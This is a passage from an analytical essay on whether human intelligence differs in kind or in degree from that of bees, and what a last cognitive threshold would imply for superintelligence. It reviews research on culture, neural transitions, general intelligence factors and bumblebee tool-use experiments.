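If this theory is right, other species should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly only humans can do, and Cantlon and Piantadosi find that other primates often do. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of that brain region, likewise describes a continuum of functions from monkeys to humans, with working memory much more developed in humans. Penn and colleagues doubt that size alone could be enough, mainly because work with LISA, a computer model of analogy, suggests that reasoning about higher-order relations is hard to build into a neural network. But a difficulty with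 one kind of model is weak evidence about what evolution could do with a larger brain.

If extra capacity gave our ancestors new kinds of thought, still more capacity might do the same for a superintelligence. Someone who explains the human threshold this way has little reason to expect it to be the last.

### Language and cumulative culture

Other researchers think the important difference is what humans learn from each other. Each human generation inherits what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, quoted by Penn and colleagues, go further. They think that if a child grew up alone on a desert island, its cognitive skills as an adult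 "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes.

Culture could act like a threshold. Suppose each generation of a group invents ten new skills and passes on half of all the skills it has. The total levels off at 20. If the group passes on 90 per cent, the total levels off at 100, and at 99 per cent it reaches 1,000. So a modest improvement in copying could greatly increase what a group knows, even if its members are no more inventive than before.

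Bumblebees can also learn from each other, so social learning alone doesn't explain why human knowledge keeps building up. The biologist Kevin Laland worked on an experiment on this question, in which chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three to four tried to open a puzzle box. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages from others, but only children copied the longer three-stage solutions. Supporters of the cultural view can point to the children's better copying, while Cantlon and Piantadosi take the result as evidence that the other species had too little information capacity. The experiment seems compatible with both views.

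If culture explains most of what humans can do, much of the gap between bees and humans is due to communities rather than individual minds. Archaeological evidence gives this some support. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that the first hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made sequences of signs that could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. So people seem to have had the necessary minds tens of thousands of years before they developed writing or science.

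But culture can't be the full explanation, because a mind has to be able to absorb it. Penn and colleagues note that decades of training have not given any animal a clear mastery of grammar. Deaf children with no sign language to learn, however, have invented their own, with grammatical structure. Penn and colleagues also describe a man who lost the ability to produce or understand sentences but still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other people's minds. He had grown up with language, so his case doesn't show what a human who never had language would be like. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) asks whether external systems of symbols might produce the whole difference.

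Some people who stress culture deny any difference in kind. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, conclude that human intelligence does not differ qualitatively from that of many animals, because those animals have everything behind our achievements except complex language, which is a large exception. Their evidence also comes mostly from animals such as dogs, chimpanzees and crows. They mention that bees build nests, but treat this as an evolved skill, like walking in humans.

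### Five changes in how nervous systems compute

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose at least five major transitions and give insects a definite place among them. They define the transitions by how information flows through a nervous system rather than by what an animal can do. A transition might at first only let an animal do the same things with less energy, but it counts as major because it changes which abilities the animal's descendants can evolve.

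| Type of nervous system | How information flows | What it made possible | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Through a diffuse net without a brain | Fast coordination of a larger body, and simple learning | Jellyfish, hydras, sea anemones |
| Centralised | From the senses to a brain, then out to the body | Combining several senses, and controlling complex bodies with limbs | Flatworms, nematodes |
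| Recurrent | In loops, so that later stages affect earlier ones | New types of working memory, selective attention, and learning of simple abstract relations | Insects |
| Laminated | Through several looping systems that work in parallel | Using the same information in different ways at once, and predicting over different timescales | Vertebrates, cephalopods |
| Reflective | Along routes that the brain can itself represent and change | Reorganising mental work to suit a new task, and efficient use of symbolic language | Humans |

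In a brain without loops, a signal passes from the senses to the muscles and then disappears. An insect's brain has loops that can keep a signal circulating, which lets the insect connect two events separated in time. The term "reflection" comes from computing, where it means a program's ability to inspect and change its own code. A reflective brain can learn both the solution to a problem and a better way to organise the work of solving it.

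Two transitions therefore separate bees from humans. Fish, birds and dogs have been through the first, so the proposal, unlike Penn and colleagues' threshold, places bees further from us than chimpanzees are. But counting transitions does not show how large the differences are, since nobody knows whether the step to lamination was larger or smaller than the step to reflection. Barron and colleagues call the transitions "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that each depends on earlier ones but is not an improvement on them. In a popular article for The Conversation, they add that a bee can learn its way around kilometres of countryside in less than 20 minutes of flying.

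The same three researchers and two colleagues later tested part of the proposal on artificial neural networks (Voudouris, Barron and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*). They trained networks to tell whether 12-letter strings obeyed the rules of artificial grammars at seven levels of difficulty. An improved type of recurrent network beat networks without loops at every level, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest lead on the hardest grammars. Simpler recurrent networks mostly did worse than those without loops, because they are hard to train. Dividing networks into parallel streams, the researchers' version of lamination, gave no overall advantage and slightly worsened performance on the hardest grammars.

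The experiment modestly supports the importance of recurrence, which insects already have. It doesn't support the importance of lamination, though recognising strings may be a poor test of what parallel systems are good for, and it didn't test reflection. So neither lamination nor reflection, the two steps between bees and humans, has much experimental support yet.

*Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024) connects the transitions with the computer science behind DragonGod's essay. It models them as positions in a hierarchy of abstract machines, ordered by which problems the machines can solve, with the Turing machine at the top. If human brains belonged there, there would be no higher position, but the hierarchy ignores speed and assumes that a Turing machine has unlimited memory.

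### What a last threshold would mean for superintelligence

If humans have crossed the last threshold, a superintelligence would have no type of thought that is closed to us, so it couldn't differ from us in kind, as we do from bees. It could still be far more capable. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. As a commenter on DragonGod's essay pointed out, a medieval lord who met someone making gunpowder wouldn't understand what was happening, and nobody thinks their brains differ in kind.

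DragonGod agrees that a superintelligence might quickly solve problems that would take humans centuries, but expects the practical gains from speed and memory to be smaller than many people think. Many useful problems involve searching through possibilities that multiply at every step. If there are ten options at each step, a million times more computing power lets a planner look only six steps further ahead. This is a good argument about blind search, but it is weaker if a superintelligence is also better at seeing which options to ignore, as a strong chess player is.

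If there are further thresholds, a superintelligence could cross one and differ from us much as we differ from bees. We might not be able to tell in advance, since we would lack the concepts to describe what we were missing. Another commenter asked which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made about itself and an ant. One answer is that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have a theory of computation, and nobody has found a physical machine that can compute something a Turing machine can't. But that theory is about what machines can calculate, and it may not cover everything involved in understanding. Deutsch's charge of supernatural thinking also seems too strong. A chimpanzee would be right to suspect that some minds can grasp things it never could, and those minds are natural.

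## The argument that minds cannot be ranked on one line

Anyone who places humans slightly above bees, or in a class of their own, assumes that the two can be ranked. Some biologists and writers on technology reject that assumption. One of their reasons is that evolution did not arrange animals on a ladder. Another is that intelligence consists of many abilities, and an animal can be very good at some and very bad at others.

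### The ladder of nature

The idea that living things form a ladder, often called the *scala naturae*, goes back to Aristotle. It lasted in psychology long after Darwin. In 1965 Bitterman, whose group later compared bees with vertebrates, still described what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Four years later, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* that no such scale exists.

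Dewey explains the argument in a psychology textbook. Lining up a rat, a cat, a monkey and a human wrongly suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. These species have evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression.

Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that researchers still use language that implies a ladder. They routinely call some mental abilities "higher" or "advanced", though biologists don't write about higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Researchers also ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. However, Greenberg, replying to Hodos and Campbell, defended a modified ladder based on levels of organisation.

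Hodos and Campbell's objection is a good reason not to treat a bee as an earlier stage in human evolution. But a ranking doesn't require a line of descent, so the objection doesn't show that we can't rank the two. We can order a bee, a rat and a human by weight even though none of them descended from another. Whether we can rank them by intelligence depends on whether it is, like weight, a single quantity that every animal has some amount of.

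### Many dimensions of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He compares minds to symphonies, which differ in melody and tempo as well as volume, whereas people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, which could be turned up from a small animal to a genius and beyond. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla, and nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways.

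A 2025 forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, makes a similar case about machines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer code and dozens of languages, but when asked for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. The post argues that humans and AI don't belong on the same line because no human has such an uneven mix of abilities. The example doesn't hold for every model, since OpenAI's o3 passed when a commenter gave it the same task. Another commenter extended the argument to animals, asking where to place chimpanzees, which would probably beat an athletic man at choosing a route through the treetops, and bees, which can count to four or five.

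These examples show that minds can differ in more than one way, but not that "smarter" is meaningless. If one mind were better than another at everything, it would be smarter no matter how many dimensions there were. Kelly must therefore also claim that this never happens, or at least not in the cases we care about.

### When one mind dominates another

One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Dominance lets us rank two minds without deciding which abilities matter most. A healthy bee probably dominates the same bee after a brain injury, but humans don't dominate bees, at least not without tools.

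| Ability | Bee | Unaided human | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by polarised light in the sky | Routine | Can barely see the pattern | Bee |
| Telling petals apart by ultraviolet markings | Routine | Can't see them | Bee |
| Learning the way home across kilometres of countryside | Minutes of flying | Usually much longer | Bee |
| Judging how many items are in a set | Up to about four | No fixed limit | Human |
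| Working out what an unfamiliar machine does | No sign of it | Often possible | Human |
| Learning a language with grammar | No sign of it | Normal in childhood | Human |
| Explaining why a method works | No sign of it | Common | Human |

Light from a blue sky vibrates more in some directions than in others, and the pattern depends on the sun's position. A bee can see this pattern, so it can keep its course when a cloud covers the sun.

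Someone could object that the bee wins these rows because of its eyes and wings, not its intelligence. A person with a polarising filter and a short lesson could also learn to navigate by polarised skylight, while no equally simple device would let a bee explain anything. If we leave out everything that depends on the senses or flight, humans may well match or beat bees on everything that remains.

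Barton and Barrett doubt that we can make this separation. They point out that researchers usually treat the first visual area of the primate brain as responsible for vision and later areas as responsible for thinking. But the later areas also process visual information, and studies have linked them to attention, working memory and number. The later areas also differ more in size between species. In macaques, the first visual area is 51 per cent of the size of ours, but the later visual areas are only 14 per cent. If much of what we call thinking grew out of seeing, we can't simply subtract the senses and compare what remains.

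This seems right about how brains work, but we can still compare what animals can do. It also means we should be suspicious of anyone who removes from the comparison only the tasks that bees do better.

The entries in such a table can also be wrong, for the same reasons that make bees hard to test. Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects, but *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that a moving container in the test was distracting them. An animal can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s, was responding to his owner's unconscious cues.

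### How weights can reverse a ranking

If neither mind dominates, we can still rank the two by deciding how much each ability counts. Suppose we give each mind a score out of 10 for steering by the sky and another for solving new problems. The bee gets 10 and 1, and the human gets 2 and 10. If both abilities count equally, the human wins by 6 to 5.5. If steering counts for 60 per cent of the total, the bee wins by 6.4 to 5.2.

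Few people would give steering that much weight, but a smaller weight can still change the size of the gap without changing the order. The human leads by 7.3 points if steering counts for 10 per cent, but by only 0.5 if it counts for 50 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on all four scores and that the human is ahead, yet disagree about whether human intelligence is a small step above a bee's.

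Counting how many abilities each mind wins doesn't avoid the problem. It gives every row of the table the same weight, so the result depends on how we divide up the rows. The human gains two more wins if we split language into grammar, vocabulary and storytelling, but the bee may catch up if we split steering by whether it uses the sun, polarised light or landmarks.

### The general factor among individuals

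Psychologists who study humans can get weights from test data. People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising such correlations, finds a single dimension behind them, which psychologists call the general factor or *g*. Tests that correlate more strongly with the others get more weight. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that *g* typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

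Burkart and colleagues also reviewed studies that looked for such a factor in other species. The best evidence comes from mice, where it usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in performance on tasks such as finding a way through a maze or telling odours apart. In one study, mice with a higher *g* also searched a complex maze more efficiently. The evidence on chimpanzees is mixed. One team gave nearly the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor in either group. Another team found one in 99 chimpanzees, using 13 similar tests.

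Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, tested whether bees that are good at one task are also good at others. Each bee first had to learn which of two colours or odours came with sugar. The experimenters then switched which one came with sugar, so the bee had to reverse what it had learned. In a separate task, they rewarded each of two colours or odours alone but not the combination, so the bee had to treat the combination as different from its parts. Some bees flew freely, and others sat in harnesses and responded by sticking out their tongues.

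In *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees*, Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with colours. The table shows the correlation between the bees' results on each pair of tasks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Experiment | Bees | First task and reversal | First task and combination | Reversal and combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
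| Finke and colleagues: colours, free-flying | 33 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Same study: odours, free-flying | 22 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Same study: colours, harnessed | 140 | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Same study: odours, harnessed | 89 | – | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Kuklovsky and colleagues: colours, free-flying | 30 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

All the correlations were statistically significant except those in the last column. The researchers counted a reversal only if the bee had passed the first task, so some of these figures are based on fewer bees and two could not be calculated. Kuklovsky and colleagues conclude that bees have separate mental modules for flexibility and for handling combinations. But all five correlations in the last column are positive and average about 0.2, so a weak link between the two abilities seems more likely than none.

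Finke and colleagues thought a general factor might explain a small part of the differences between bees. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, reanalysed the data on free-flying bees and found that such a factor explained much more of the variation, 46.8 per cent with colours and 52.3 per cent with odours, which is about as much as in humans. They stress that other researchers need to replicate the result.

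There are reasons for caution besides the small samples. With only three tasks, one factor can reproduce the three correlations almost perfectly, so the analysis had little chance of detecting a second. The factor also correlated with performance on the first task at 0.94 for colours and 0.997 for odours, so it might reflect little more than how well a bee learns a simple association. Different bees did the colour and odour experiments, so the reanalysis can't show whether a bee that is good with colours is also good with odours. An earlier study by Finke's group found no clear correlation between the two abilities.

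The evidence from bumblebees is similar but narrower. In *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, Raine and Chittka (2012) tested 18 workers and found that those that learned a colour association faster also tended to learn its reversal faster (a correlation of 0.60). Finke and colleagues cite other honeybee experiments that found trade-offs, such as between learning odours and learning landmarks. A strong general factor would make such trade-offs surprising.

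### Why a general factor gives no common unit

Even a strong general factor in bees would not put bees and humans on the same scale. A factor score, like an IQ, gives an individual's position within a group. If a bee and a person are each one standard deviation above the average for their species, we still can't tell how their intelligence compares. We can compare the heights of a sunflower and a child because a metre is the same length for both, but these scores don't tell us how a standard deviation among bees compares with one among humans.

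The general factor also depends on what varies within a group. Nearly all human adults can speak, so the ability to speak at all has little effect on differences in *g* among them, but it is a large part of the difference between humans and bees. A factor derived from differences among people could therefore leave out much of what separates people from insects.

The factor may not even have the same cause in both species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues suggest that in insects it might partly reflect the general condition of the nervous system, which a virus or a harmful mutation could damage. If so, a bee might score high just because it is healthy. The factor would then help explain why bees differ from each other, but it wouldn't measure how far they are from us.

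Using the same tests for both species would help, but it wouldn't be enough. The team that found no general factor in chimpanzees or children did find that the tests grouped into two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, so the same total score could represent a different mixture of abilities in each species. The problem would be worse with bees and humans, because most adults who understood the bees' colour test would get full marks, and a factor can't be calculated if everyone has the same score.

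### The general factor between species

Another approach treats each species, rather than each individual, as one data point. Burkart and colleagues call a general factor of this type capital *G*. *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined laboratory studies of nonhuman primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better than others across many types of task. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) used published reports of behaviours such as tool use, innovation and learning from others. It found that primate species that scored highly on one measure tended to score highly on the rest.

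These studies support a ranking more directly than studies of a single species, because they compare different species on the same measures. They also count against Macphail's hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates are all equally intelligent. But primates are close relatives with similar eyes and hands, so tasks that suit all of them are fairly easy to find. Humans are also good at tool use and copying others. A factor based on these abilities may rank primates reasonably well but still be a poor way to rank bees.

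Researchers also disagree about what a general factor is. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Burkart and colleagues describe a model that shows how this could be true. In it, mental abilities start out independent but help each other develop, as better memory might help a child learn words. The abilities end up correlated, though no single quantity caused them all. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also have concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability.

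Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, accept that both types of factor exist but note that the evidence becomes ambiguous when researchers analyse individuals and species together. Burkart and colleagues themselves think the results on primates are consistent with general intelligence but still need validation.

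### An incomplete order is still an order

People who want to compare minds can accept most of these objections. Dominance gives what mathematicians call a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Such an order can still be meaningful. Ancestry, for example, places your grandmother before you but doesn't rank you against your cousin.

Full dominance is too strict a test for most purposes, since a single odd skill is enough to prevent it. But the idea of superintelligence makes sense without it, because a superintelligence by definition far exceeds the best humans at *nearly* all cognitive tasks. It could still lose to a person at a few tasks, and perhaps to a squirrel at remembering where acorns are buried. Suppose it beats the best human by five points on 98 tasks out of 100 and loses by five points on the other two. The human would score higher overall only if those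 two tasks had more than half of the total weight. Near-dominance therefore makes the choice of weights much less important, though it can still matter.

The same reasoning ranks humans above bees, but less securely, because the result depends on who writes the list of tasks. Barton and Barrett complain that psychologists test animals for abilities taken from human psychology. A list based on a bee's life might include recognising nestmates by smell and building a honeycomb in the dark, and unaided people would do badly on it. Still, people can learn to do much of what is on the bee's list, with instruments if necessary, and researchers have learned to read the dances that direct honeybees to food. Bees have made no comparable progress on the human list. This seems a good reason to rank humans higher without choosing exact weights for the tasks.

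Kelly also objects that near-dominance may be impossible. He argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. Machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel endorsed Kelly's objections on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, while Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds them unconvincing.

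Trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. A smartphone is a better camera, calculator and map than many older devices that did only one of these things, because its makers had better components. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs in evolved brains need not limit machines. A machine could also contain specialists, or call on them, as a person uses a calculator. And a superintelligence would only have to beat humans, who are not the best possible specialists at most of the things they do.

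One commenter on the forum post expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On that view, a single line would be misleading during the change but would summarize the whole trend reasonably well. The author disagreed, and thought one dimension would describe the trend poorly even if AI did surpass humans broadly.

The commenter is right that a line can show the order, but the distances along it are harder to justify. Suppose a bee, a human and a superintelligence each play noughts and crosses. A careful human never loses, so a superintelligence can't play any better, and the whole gap is between the bee and the human. If they multiply long numbers instead, almost all of the gap could be between the human and the superintelligence. Both tasks fit the same order, but to say which gap is larger overall, we have to choose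 again how much weight to give each task.

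## What bees have been shown to do

Since about 2000, researchers have kept finding tasks that bees unexpectedly pass. Few people dispute that the bees passed, but there is disagreement about how, because there is often a simple way to pass a test that was meant to require an abstract idea or a plan.

### Same, different, above and below

In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees can learn to choose the option that matches a sample. A bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between a blue disc and a yellow one at the ends of the arms. The matching disc always had the sugar. Once the bees had learned this, the experimenters replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes. Although the bees had not been trained on stripes, they tended to choose the ones that ran the same way as the sample's. Bees trained to match smells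 also tended to match colours. Other bees learned to pick whatever differed from the sample and also applied this rule to new items.

A rule such as "after blue, choose blue" would not have helped a bee choose between the stripes. But the bees may not have needed an idea of sameness to do so. Nerve cells often respond less to something they have just responded to, so a repeated colour, pattern or smell can produce a weaker signal than a new one. A bee could learn to approach whatever gives the weaker signal. In 2018, Cope and colleagues showed that a simple computer model of the bee's brain could learn to match in this way and transfer the rule to new items.

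Recognising that something has just appeared is still useful and works across the senses. It falls short of reasoning about relations between relations, which Penn and colleagues think only humans can do.

Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and Giurfa (2011) trained some honeybees to choose cards on which a shape appeared above a fixed reference shape, and trained others to choose cards with the shape below it. The bees still did well with shapes they had never seen. Slow-motion film later showed that a bee can pass this kind of test by checking the lower shape. If the reference is always at the bottom of the rewarded cards, the bee only has to look there for something familiar.

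In a 2012 experiment, the same group removed the fixed reference. Some bees got sugar for choosing pairs of shapes stacked one above the other, and others for choosing pairs side by side. The two shapes in a rewarded pair were always different. With new shapes, the bees preferred the rewarded layout, and they also preferred pairs of different shapes to pairs of identical ones. Checking the lower shape wouldn't have helped them. But a stacked pair is taller than it is wide, so a bee might choose the right layout from its outline without any concept of "above".

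### Counting and zero

Howard and colleagues (2018) trained honeybees to choose whichever of two cards had fewer shapes, using cards with one to four shapes. When then offered a blank card and a card with shapes, the bees tended to choose the blank one, and did so more reliably when the other card had many shapes than when it had one. Howard and colleagues concluded that bees treat "nothing" as a quantity at the low end of the number line.

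Cards with different numbers of shapes usually differ in other ways too, since more shapes tend to mean more edges and a busier pattern. MaBouDi and colleagues (2021) trained bees on cards of this type, then ran extra tests to separate number from the other features, and found that the bees had learned those features rather than number. A simple model that couldn't count also learned the task and reproduced some behaviour that other researchers had taken as evidence of a number sense. The result with zero therefore has a simpler explanation, because a bee that has learned to prefer the less busy card will prefer a blank one.

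The evidence that bees can count is better when the items come one after another. Dacke and Srinivasan (2008) trained honeybees to find food at a particular landmark along a tunnel, such as the third, and varied the distances between landmarks so that the bees couldn't rely on how far they had flown. The bees still searched mostly near the right landmark, up to about the fourth, which a preference for busier or plainer patterns can't explain.

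### Pulling strings

In string-pulling tests, an artificial flower with sugar water lies under a low transparent table, and a string attached to it sticks out at the edge. Few bumblebees work out on their own that they can pull the string, so experimenters usually train them in stages. In the training videos for *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, the table first covers half the flower and then three-quarters of it, so that the bee learns to slide the flower out before it needs the string.

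Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, tested whether bumblebees understand that pulling a string moves the flower attached to it. In each of nine experiments, the bees chose between a flower with an intact string and a flower whose string was not connected to it. A bee that understands what the string does won't pull the disconnected one.

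| Training | Strings in the test | Bees that chose the intact string first |
|---|---|---|
| No strings | Straight | 10 of 21 |
| White strings | Straight | 13 of 18 |
| White strings | Straight, with the broken one pointing at its flower | 17 of 18 |
| Green strings | Straight, in a new colour | 7 of 10 |
| Blue strings | Straight, in a new colour | 14 of 16 |
| Strings partly hidden from view | Straight | 10 of 15 |
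| Strings never visible while joined to a flower | Straight | 5 of 10 |
| Straight strings | Intact one coiled | 11 of 20 |
| Straight strings | Both coiled | 10 of 19 |

Bees with no experience of strings chose at random. Trained bees usually preferred the intact string, even in a new colour. The preference was clearer over the whole test than in the first choices, and bees in the second experiment chose correctly 76 per cent of the time. But trained bees chose at random when the intact string was coiled. They also failed if experimenters had kept them from seeing a string joined to a flower during training. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bees had memorised a "lollipop shape" and pulled whatever looked like it.

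This fits the results well, although a coiled string might also be hard for a bee to make out, since bees have much coarser vision than we do. Some animals with a reputation for cleverness also struggle with such tests. Wen and colleagues note that dogs and cats fail them when they have to find the solution spontaneously. New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, show no clear preference for the intact string if they can't see the food move as they pull.

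### A box that no bee opened alone

For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box that a bee can open only in two steps. The bee must first push a blue tab out of the way, for which it gets no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid and uncover the sugar.

Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way. Even training bees to open the box was difficult, and took about two days per bee. They kept pushing at the blocked red tab and did not touch the blue one until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it.

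The experimenters then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators. After up to 13 hours together, 5 of the 15 opened a box on their own in a test with no reward, although they had never received sugar for the first step. Two of them went on to open ten or more.

All five bees that learned to open the box had watched demonstrators do it in one continuous movement, squeezing past the blue tab and on to the red one. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open it. With such small numbers this could be luck, but it suggests a fairly simple explanation. A bee that follows close behind a squeezing demonstrator reaches the food soon after passing the blue tab, so it may be able to link the tab with the food without understanding that the blue tab blocks the red one.

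Bridges and colleagues argue that their result challenges the common view that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't have invented alone. The bees do seem to have learned this way, but the experimenters devised the solution and taught it to the first bees. In human culture, people also invent the new steps, and nobody has seen bees build up a skill like this one from their own inventions.

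### The ball and the flower on the ceiling

In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in which bumblebees seemed to find a new solution without a demonstrator. Loukola's earlier work had relied more on training. In one study, described in PBS's *Bees can use tools and train other bees to use them too*, bees watched a demonstrator move the farthest of several balls because the nearer ones were glued down. On their own turn, they took a more efficient route than the demonstrator had. They may just have learned that moving a ball brings sugar and used the first one they came to.

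The new experiment copied a famous test from over a century ago, in which the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left boxes nearby. The chimp stacked the boxes and climbed up. Because bees can fly, the researchers needed a space where flying wouldn't help. According to Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, they used a round arena about 10 centimetres wide and 3.2 centimetres high, which was too low for a bee to fly in but too high for it to reach the ceiling from the floor.

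A bee first found sugar water in a blue artificial flower on the floor, near a foam ball. Next, the ball covered the flower, and the bee had to push the ball away to drink. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. A bee could reach the flower by rolling the ball into that pit and climbing on top. Each bee had one attempt of up to 15 minutes.

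About 75 per cent of the bees with this full preparation succeeded. Loukola told Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* that he had expected 15 to 20 per cent. A second group had learned about the flower but not the ball, and a third had learned about neither. Prisco reports that the bees in these groups could not solve the problem, while Courthouse News reports only that they were less likely to. Bhambore told Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* that a few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower. The researchers had to count these bees as failures.

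### How much the bees already knew

The study's supporters and critics disagree most about the step in which the bee pushes the ball off the flower. The University of Oulu's press release, *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". But the researchers' own data record, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), lists moving the ball to reach a reward as part of the preparation.

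In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, Raihani, who studies animal intelligence, finds the experiments hard to dismiss but thinks this training is crucial, because bees without it never got the food. She suspects that the successful bees had learned to associate moving the ball with getting food, and that bees can't reason their way to the solution without that association.

Loukola's explanation is that the bees had to stop being afraid of the ball and want the flower. He accepts that they could learn to push the ball off the flower without understanding anything, but in the test they had to do nearly the opposite and bring the ball to the flower. Nobody had rewarded them for that or for climbing on the ball.

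Both explanations could be partly right. A bee that associated moving the ball with getting food would start pushing, but it wouldn't know from that association where to push. But we can't tell from the three groups whether the bees needed the reward for pushing or only time to get used to the ball. Finding out would require a fourth group that had met a harmless ball but never got sugar for moving it.

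In 1945, Herbert Birch found that most of his young chimpanzees failed to rake in food with a stick until they had spent a few days playing with sticks. Like the bees, the chimps needed experience, but they had received no food for using the sticks. Bridges's bees would not push the blue tab until they were rewarded for it. This gives some support to Raihani's view that a bee needs a reward for an action before it will use that action to solve a problem.

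### Could the bees have been playing?

Bumblebees like to roll balls. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, had already studied this as a possible form of play. A bee might therefore roll the ball for its own sake, happen to push it under the flower and then notice that it could climb up. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola concedes that the first test doesn't rule this out. Chance could also explain why the fully prepared bees did better, since bees that aren't afraid of a ball will move it more and so are more likely to get it into the right place by accident.

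The researchers ran three further tests to deal with this. *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) gives the results.

| Test | What the bee had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier | Move the ball through a small opening to a flower it couldn't see from the ball's starting point | 16 of 22 succeeded |
| Three barriers | Move the ball through several compartments, with even less chance to glimpse the flower | No significant difference from the control group |
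| Two hidden compartments | Move the ball into the compartment with the flower, which was also out of sight | 23 of 30 succeeded, 16 of them without trying the wrong compartment first |

Some press reports give these figures for the wrong test. Scientific American, for example, gives 16 of 22 as the result for the basic task, but Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* confirms that this figure comes from the test with one barrier.

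The one-barrier result makes it unlikely that the bees only steered the ball towards something they could see. It is weaker evidence against the play explanation, because the data record lists no control group for this test, so we don't know how often a bee would have moved the ball to the same place with no flower there. The three-barrier test had a control group, and the bees with a flower to reach did not do significantly better than the bees without one. We would expect this if the bees were playing. The test may also have been too hard, or too small to detect a difference, but it doesn't support the idea that the bees had a goal. Some bees rolled the ball with no reward present, which Courthouse News treats as a sign of sophistication, but it seems at least as good a sign of play.

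In the remaining test, there were two compartments, and the bees had seen earlier which one the flower was above. Raihani says they "overwhelmingly" took the ball to the correct side, which seems too strong. The bees succeeded 23 times out of 30, but a wrong move did not end the test, and seven bees succeeded after trying the wrong compartment first. A bee that pushed the ball around at random would therefore have had a better than even chance of eventually succeeding, so we would expect more than 15 successes by chance.

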